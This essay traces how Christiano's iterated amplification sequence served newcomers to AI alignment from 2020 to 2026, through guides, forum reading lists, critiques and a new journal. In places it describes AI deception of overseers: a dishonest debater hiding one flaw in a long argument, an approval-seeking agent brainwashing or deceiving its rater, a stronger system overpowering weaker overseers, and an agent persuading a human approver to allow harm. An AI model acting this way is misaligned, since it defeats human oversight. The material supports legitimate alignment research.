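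## The sequence as introductory reading, 2020 to 2026

Chi Nguyen began studying iterated amplification in the summer of 2019, on a research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, with no background in machine learning, computer science or AI safety. Nguyen spent about four weeks writing a guide and planned to restructure and correct it, but had not done so a year later. On 15 August 2020 Nguyen published it as it stood, as *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*. It covers nothing released after September 2019.

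The amplification sequence had been complete for about half a year when Nguyen started writing an introduction to amplification. Nguyen thought that people who didn't work on amplification directly were still often confused about it, which made it hard for technical people to contribute and for anyone else to assess the work. Nguyen also thought that none of the existing introductions was both complete and easy to read. Nguyen aimed for both, and chose to be "wrong rather than vague" so that other people could find the mistakes.

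### Corrections left in the text

Christiano reviewed the first third to half of the guide. Nguyen left his comments in the text, beside the sentences they correct, and some of them change the picture considerably:

| Nguyen's description | Christiano's comment |
|---|---|
| The AI should not make catastrophic mistakes | The method is meant to prevent only *intentional* catastrophic actions |
| The method is a safe version of self-play, in which a system learns by playing against itself | It has no particular connection to self-play, and should compete with deep learning in general |
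| The loop could take anything from seconds to millennia | It runs in parallel with training, so it takes exactly as long as training |
| Ideally, one AI improves itself until it is the strongest possible | Ideally, the result is as good as anything developers could make by applying machine learning directly, and probably consists of many narrower systems |
| A corrigible AI is always intent-aligned | He didn't really think so, "though I may well have said it" |

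Nguyen read carefully and explains Christiano's narrow definition of alignment well later in the guide. But the first error in the table concerns the distinction between bad intentions and mistakes, which Christiano drew in the second essay of the series.

In a draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Shah called the guide significantly more comprehensive than earlier descriptions. He found the errors together with their corrections more useful than a clean text, because they showed him what other readers were probably getting wrong. The LessWrong moderator who chose the guide for the site's curated section agreed. Christiano's series has no list of common misreadings because Zhu's planned appendix was dropped.

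Nguyen also distinguishes intent alignment from four similar kinds of alignment. The first is trying to do the specific thing the user wants, such as painting a wall blue, instead of trying to do whatever the user wants. An AI aligned in this way might carry on painting the wall blue after the user had changed their mind. The other three are succeeding in doing what the user wants, trying to do what is morally right, and succeeding in doing what is morally right. None of the five implies any of the others.

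Nguyen also describes the loop in terms of gains and losses. Amplification raises a system's ability from *X* to *X* + *a*, and distillation then lowers it to *X* + *a* − *d*. A round is normally worthwhile only if *a* is greater than *d*. A system that starts at 10, and each round gains 5 from teamwork and loses 2 in training, reaches 13 after one round and 19 after three. If it loses 5 in training instead, it stays at 10 after every round.

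Another of Nguyen's examples shows why the series needs both reliability and security amplification. Kim is very unlikely to steal just for fun in any one year, but over 10,000 years the risk adds up. A vote among three copies of Kim would prevent most isolated lapses. But if Kim always steals when Kim's crush suggests it, the crush can suggest it to all three copies, and they will all vote to steal.

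In the second half of the guide, which Christiano did not review, Nguyen collects reasons why the method might fail. Some work may be impossible to divide, just as nine people can't share a pregnancy and finish it in a month. Wei Dai had also pointed out that a tree of people might be much better at some tasks than at others. If designing more destructive nuclear weapons is easier to break down than getting people to cooperate for peace, amplification could make the world more dangerous even if every assistant in the tree means well.

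Nguyen couldn't answer some of the readers' questions. When one reader asked which papers or posts represented Christiano's current views on corrigibility, Nguyen offered three links from old notes without vouching that any of them was up to date. The series has a chapter on corrigibility, but Christiano wrote it in 2017, and by 2020 Nguyen couldn't tell how much of the chapter he would still defend, despite having spent weeks explaining his agenda.

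### Harth's question to Pace

In November 2020 Rafael Harth published a shorter guide. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (Harth, 2020) takes about 18 minutes to read and presents the two methods as alternative ways of producing a training signal when the system is more capable than the people judging it. For readers who want something else, Harth lists Christiano's series, the podcast interview and Nguyen's guide. One commenter wasn't convinced that another explanation was needed, but thought this was a good one to recommend. Beginners could now choose between introductions by Cotra, Zhu, Nguyen and Harth, as well as Christiano's own essays.

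Harth had also read much of the series twice without seeing how its opening essay related to the rest. Under *The steering problem*, Harth asked Ben Pace, who had praised the essay, what Pace liked about it. Harth had expected the first essay to be closely tied to the training scheme and, when it wasn't, took that "as evidence that I've misunderstood something". Readers who trust the order of a series can waste a lot of time looking for a connection that the author never made.

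Pace valued the essay for its motivation, but Harth thought the motivation was trivial. Harth wrote that most training procedures are obviously *outer-misaligned*, meaning that they train a system to pursue a goal that isn't what its developers really want. Harth therefore thought that a procedure that might avoid this, and might also work for very capable systems, clearly deserves attention. Pace replied that nobody had named outer alignment or written it up when the series came out.

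Harth therefore came to the series already knowing why anyone should worry about a machine that does well-defined tasks brilliantly, and wanted to get to the method. Pace, who had read the essays when they were new, had needed to learn this first, as had other early readers. No single opening could have suited both Harth and Pace, and the one Christiano chose became less useful as the field's vocabulary improved.

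Pace also told Harth that many more people now understood Christiano's work at a basic level than had three years earlier. He credited the series, Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Christiano's later essay "What failure looks like", the writings of alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, and other people's LessWrong posts. Harth had felt like a student trying to debate a professor after five minutes of research, but agreed that it would be a really good sign if the area had become more accessible.

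Pace helped build the Forum, so he heard from many researchers but also had reason to think well of the result. His account doesn't separate the series from the other writings. Zhu wrote the FAQ before the Forum opened, while "What failure looks like" appeared on the Forum but isn't in the series. If Pace was right about the improvement, some of the credit belongs to the Forum for publishing new work, whatever the old essays contributed.

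### The Forum's reading list

In 2021 the AI Alignment Forum's team revised *Welcome & FAQ!*, its introduction for visitors. The team hoped the site would become "the archive and library of the field", and advised newcomers to start with four series covering different ways of thinking about alignment. The first three were the ones the Forum had launched with, and the fourth was "AGI Safety from First Principles" by Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher. Newcomers could then post their own thoughts on LessWrong for feedback.

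The team's three examples of the Forum's top-voted posts were "What failure looks like", "Are we in an AI overhang?" and "Embedded Agents". Christiano wrote the first, and the third opens the *Embedded Agency* series. None is from the amplification sequence, though the team was recommending essays from that sequence to beginners.

The AI Alignment Forum team had also changed the rules for outsiders. In 2018, Amina, the programmer with a comment about the word "overseer", needed a member to notice it on LessWrong and promote it. From August 2021, she could submit it on the Forum herself. The team promised to decide within three days and to give at least one sentence of explanation if it rejected the comment. Either way, her comment would appear on LessWrong immediately, and the team could consider members' replies there when deciding.

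This did not make her a member. The Forum had only 50 to 100 members, about as many as at its launch, and working professionally on alignment did not necessarily qualify someone. The team was likely to offer membership only after several existing members were excited about a person's work. The team said this was because every member could promote other people's posts, so members had to trust one another.

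A reader who became interested in alignment in late 2021 soon gave the team feedback on its reading list. The FAQ was the first place they found clear advice, and they followed it "quite seriously/literally". *Embedded Agency* came first on the list, so they began with its illustrated version, which they found a confusing introduction but later came to appreciate. They also did not realise at first that anything important existed outside the four recommended series. They suggested that the team add a link to AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course with a much longer reading list, and mention other courses such as MLAB.

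The reader described this as "just one data point of user testing", and it concerns a different series. It is still a reason for caution about using votes to choose introductory reading, because LessWrong users had ranked the opening post of *Embedded Agency* first in the 2018 Review. People who already know the field can recognise original work but may have forgotten what beginners find hard.

Somebody later commented that the list was even more out of date, with nothing on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), and that Christiano's work now extended far beyond amplification. In one reply, a team member agreed that something should change and offered to lightly edit and use any replacement paragraph that people sent in. In another, a team member said they had been meaning to update the list for a while, since lots of good work had come out in the previous year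 and a half.

In November 2026 the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* still recommended the same four series in the same order, with the complaints below them. The rules for members and outsiders had not changed since 2021 either. The list described Christiano as being at ARC, which had become accurate again when he returned there in August. The amplification sequence had stayed in front of newcomers for five years because the team neglected the page, so the sequence's place on the list is poor evidence that anyone had recently judged it a good introduction.

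### Whether anyone still pursued the method

At least one newcomer reached the amplification sequence through the FAQ, enjoyed the first few essays, and then noticed that many of them dated from 2018. A March 2021 article by Christiano gave the reader the impression that Christiano had found problems with iterated amplification and moved on to a method called imitative generalization. The reader asked under the series on LessWrong whether anyone was still pursuing the older "paradigm".

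Christiano answered that iterated amplification was still a plausible way to train machine-learning systems with superhuman abilities, but that nobody had worked it out in detail and every version was unsatisfactory in some way. He also thought the method had limits, which he and others had described since the series ended.

One limit concerns *inaccessible information*, which a model may have but its overseers cannot check or draw out. A team of people and assistants reaches an answer by steps that make sense to whoever takes them, but a large network can also learn patterns that nobody can break down into such steps. Similarly, an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say why. A team that works only through explicit questions and answers may have to do without such hunches, and a rival system that uses them will perform better.

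Another limit is on the size of the imaginary tree of people whose work the model is supposed to reproduce. The scheme had been meant to match an exponentially large team. Beth Barnes had explored a similar problem in debate, known as *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater can present a very long argument with a mistake that neither side can locate. If one step in 10,000 is wrong and looks just like the others, a judge with time to check ten steps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, and an honest opponent who knows that the conclusion is false can't say where to look. Christiano still thought the tree could be arbitrarily large compared with the overseer, but it now seemed that the models' abilities limited its size.

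He had discussed some of these problems before the series came out. At the time, he said, it wasn't clear whether they would require small adjustments or a fundamental change to the algorithm.

The problems led him to *imitative generalization*. A network trained on thousands of labelled recordings to identify birds by their songs may rely on the songs, or it may rely on the hiss of one microphone whose owner recorded mostly nightingales. With imitative generalization, developers instead look for written notes that people find believable and that help people label the old recordings correctly. They then train a model to label new recordings as people with those notes would. People would have good reason to reject a note that hissing means a nightingale, even if it fit the old recordings well.

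Christiano regarded this method as "pretty contiguous" with iterated amplification. It relied on very similar assumptions, and HCH, the idealised tree of people, limited its abilities in basically the same way. He knew it could not handle every case, at least without a lot of difficult further work, and he and his colleagues were now focusing on the hardest cases.

He also rejected the word "paradigm" for iterated amplification and imitative generalization. He called them "training strategies", each meant for systems that researchers had not previously known how to align. The paradigm, in his view, was his general way of doing research, and he explained it by comparing it with recursive reward modelling, the DeepMind proposal in which agents trained on easier tasks help people judge the next agent.

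Recursive reward modelling avoids some of the limits because people can judge an action by its results. The system can then get credit for the nurse's hunch if the patient does get worse, even though nobody could have justified it beforehand. But a group of weaker agents has to keep a stronger one under control, and a failure could be catastrophic. Developers would probably also judge plans in advance, which should catch the predictably dangerous ones. The system could then cause serious trouble only if it overpowered slightly weaker agents with a plan that had not looked dangerous.

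In 2018 Christiano had told DeepMind's Jan Leike that recursive reward modelling fitted his own framework, but he now said that it belonged to a different research paradigm. He thought it would clearly break down in some possible situations, though quite plausibly these would arise only long after AI had transformed the world. He was not comfortable relying on that kind of luck. Most researchers wanted to find out whether a method worked in practice, while Christiano preferred to look for any case in which it went badly wrong. He called this a choice of method and did not argue that the others were mistaken.

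His answer is one of the clearest accounts of how the programme changed, and he gave it only because a newcomer asked. The Forum's builders had hoped for this kind of exchange. But his answer is in the comments on the series, and the preface still describes iterated amplification as the most concrete framework available. A short note in the preface, like the one Christiano had added to "Approval-directed agents", would have reached readers who skip the comments.

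### Readers who reject the method

People who don't believe in the method also use the series. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, refers readers to it for "a curated overview as of 2018" in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. Byrnes has always doubted that any of Christiano's algorithms would work very well, but wants to save the idea of an AI that does only what its overseer would approve of.

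Byrnes starts from a comparison by Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. An agent that tries to get the highest possible number from its utility function, the rule that scores how good an outcome is, can succeed by rewriting the function. If it uses its *present* function to judge every plan, it has no reason to do this, because a plan to rewrite the function scores badly. Similarly, an agent that wants a high rating from a person can get one by deceiving or brainwashing them. The approval-directed answer is to let the person, as they are now, judge the plan, and they will presumably reject a plan to brainwash them.

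This leaves two difficulties. An AI would probably have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far more than people could read, so it needs a learned substitute for the person, which may differ from the original. The substitute also limits what the AI can do. If an AI trying to invent new technology considers an idea no human has heard of, an imitation of a human can't tell whether the idea is worth exploring. Iterated amplification was supposed to address both problems by giving the overseer a team of assistants, but Byrnes doesn't accept that it would.

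Byrnes uses human pride as his model instead. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest might win Hugh's approval later, but the Hugh whom Alex imagines while planning is appalled by the trick. This gives Alex a reason to drop the plan, even if it would certainly succeed. Byrnes thinks this shows that an intelligent mind can be roughly approval-directed, though he has no plan yet for building an AI that is. One commenter asked how anyone would correct the imagined Hugh if his approval drifted away from what is good. Byrnes answered only that the post contained no plan for alignment.

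Byrnes mainly objects that Christiano's algorithms would never produce an AI powerful enough to matter much, either as a threat or as a defence. Another commenter doubted this, because GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Language models begin by learning to imitate human text, so the example counts against any general claim that systems that start from imitation can't go far beyond it, though it doesn't directly test iterated amplification.

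Byrnes disagreed with much of the work in the sequence, but he could refer to years of it with one link instead of choosing from dozens of separate essays on the old blog. He also took up Christiano's suggestion that the intuitions might matter more than the scheme.

The scheme's name has acquired another use. Nguyen warned in 2020 that "iterated distillation and amplification" could mean either Christiano's safety agenda or a general way of training AI. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, it is a way of making AI more capable. When Nguyen listed the argument that the loop can be very powerful among the agenda's contributions, Christiano commented that he hadn't added much there, since other people "already had this covered". Readers who come to the series from *AI 2027* will find that Christiano was mostly concerned with whether the assistants stay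 aligned from one round to the next.

### A journal for alignment research

In 2018 the Forum's builders preferred a website to a journal because they expected peer review on a website to be faster and more comprehensive. In 2026 another group decided that the field needed a journal. In *The Alignment Journal* (2026), MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions.

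The Alignment Journal's founders agreed with half of the 2018 argument. In their first announcement, they wrote that online forums avoid the slowness of established venues, but generally at the expense of "quality certification and institutional legitimacy". In a later post on the journal's policies, they named the Alignment Forum as an example. It publishes very quickly, and a few papers there get close attention, but most work gets no deep expert review. Experts gain little from reviewing there because universities regard it as informal. The amplification sequence fits this description fairly well, since Christiano's definition of alignment drew far more comments than the unfinished parts of the scheme.

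The founders intend to pay experts to review papers closely. One possible rate in the Alignment Journal's plan was $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. Under this rate, reviewers would also earn $100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing a public summary. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, finished two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500.

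They had tried a simpler version at a 2025 conference called ODYSSEY, for about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond in later discussion. The organisers couldn't tell how much of the early speed was due to the money, because the conference also had deadlines. They had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the payments.

The summary, or "reviewer abstract", is the part that would have helped Christiano's early readers most. In it, a reviewer explains in one to three paragraphs what a paper contributes, where it is weak, how it relates to earlier work and who should read it. For years, readers of the amplification essays had to get this information from newsletters, comment threads and guides by people like Nguyen.

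Many of those essays would probably not qualify for the journal, however. The Alignment Journal accepts conceptual arguments if they are "precise enough to be wrong", and its editors decline essays about a research agenda that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. "Capability amplification" might have had a chance because it defines an obstruction. Christiano's definition of alignment was probably too imprecise, yet it provoked the most useful argument in the series. A forum can publish an idea while it is still imprecise and let other people refine it.

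The journal will also preserve each paper unchanged. Forum authors can correct their posts at any time, but Christiano rarely corrected those in the series. Journal readers at least know that the text is fixed and that they have to look elsewhere for later developments.

Several people from the earlier discussions are involved in the Alignment Journal. Christiano is on its advisory board, and his biography there lists iterated amplification among the methods his research develops. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on debate, is another adviser. Vanessa Kosoy is one of the senior editors and will help decide which papers meet the journal's standard of precision. In 2018 she argued that Christiano's definition of alignment was too weak and too vague.

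The founders don't want to replace the Forum. They announced the editorial board on it and plan to publicise submitted papers there so that researchers can volunteer to review whatever interests them. In October 2026 the Alignment Journal's home page listed a paper under review about AI agents that carry out long tasks. According to its summary, having a person approve every step creates a bottleneck, a sophisticated agent might persuade even a diligent person to allow something harmful, and delegating the review to other AI agents raises the same alignment problem.
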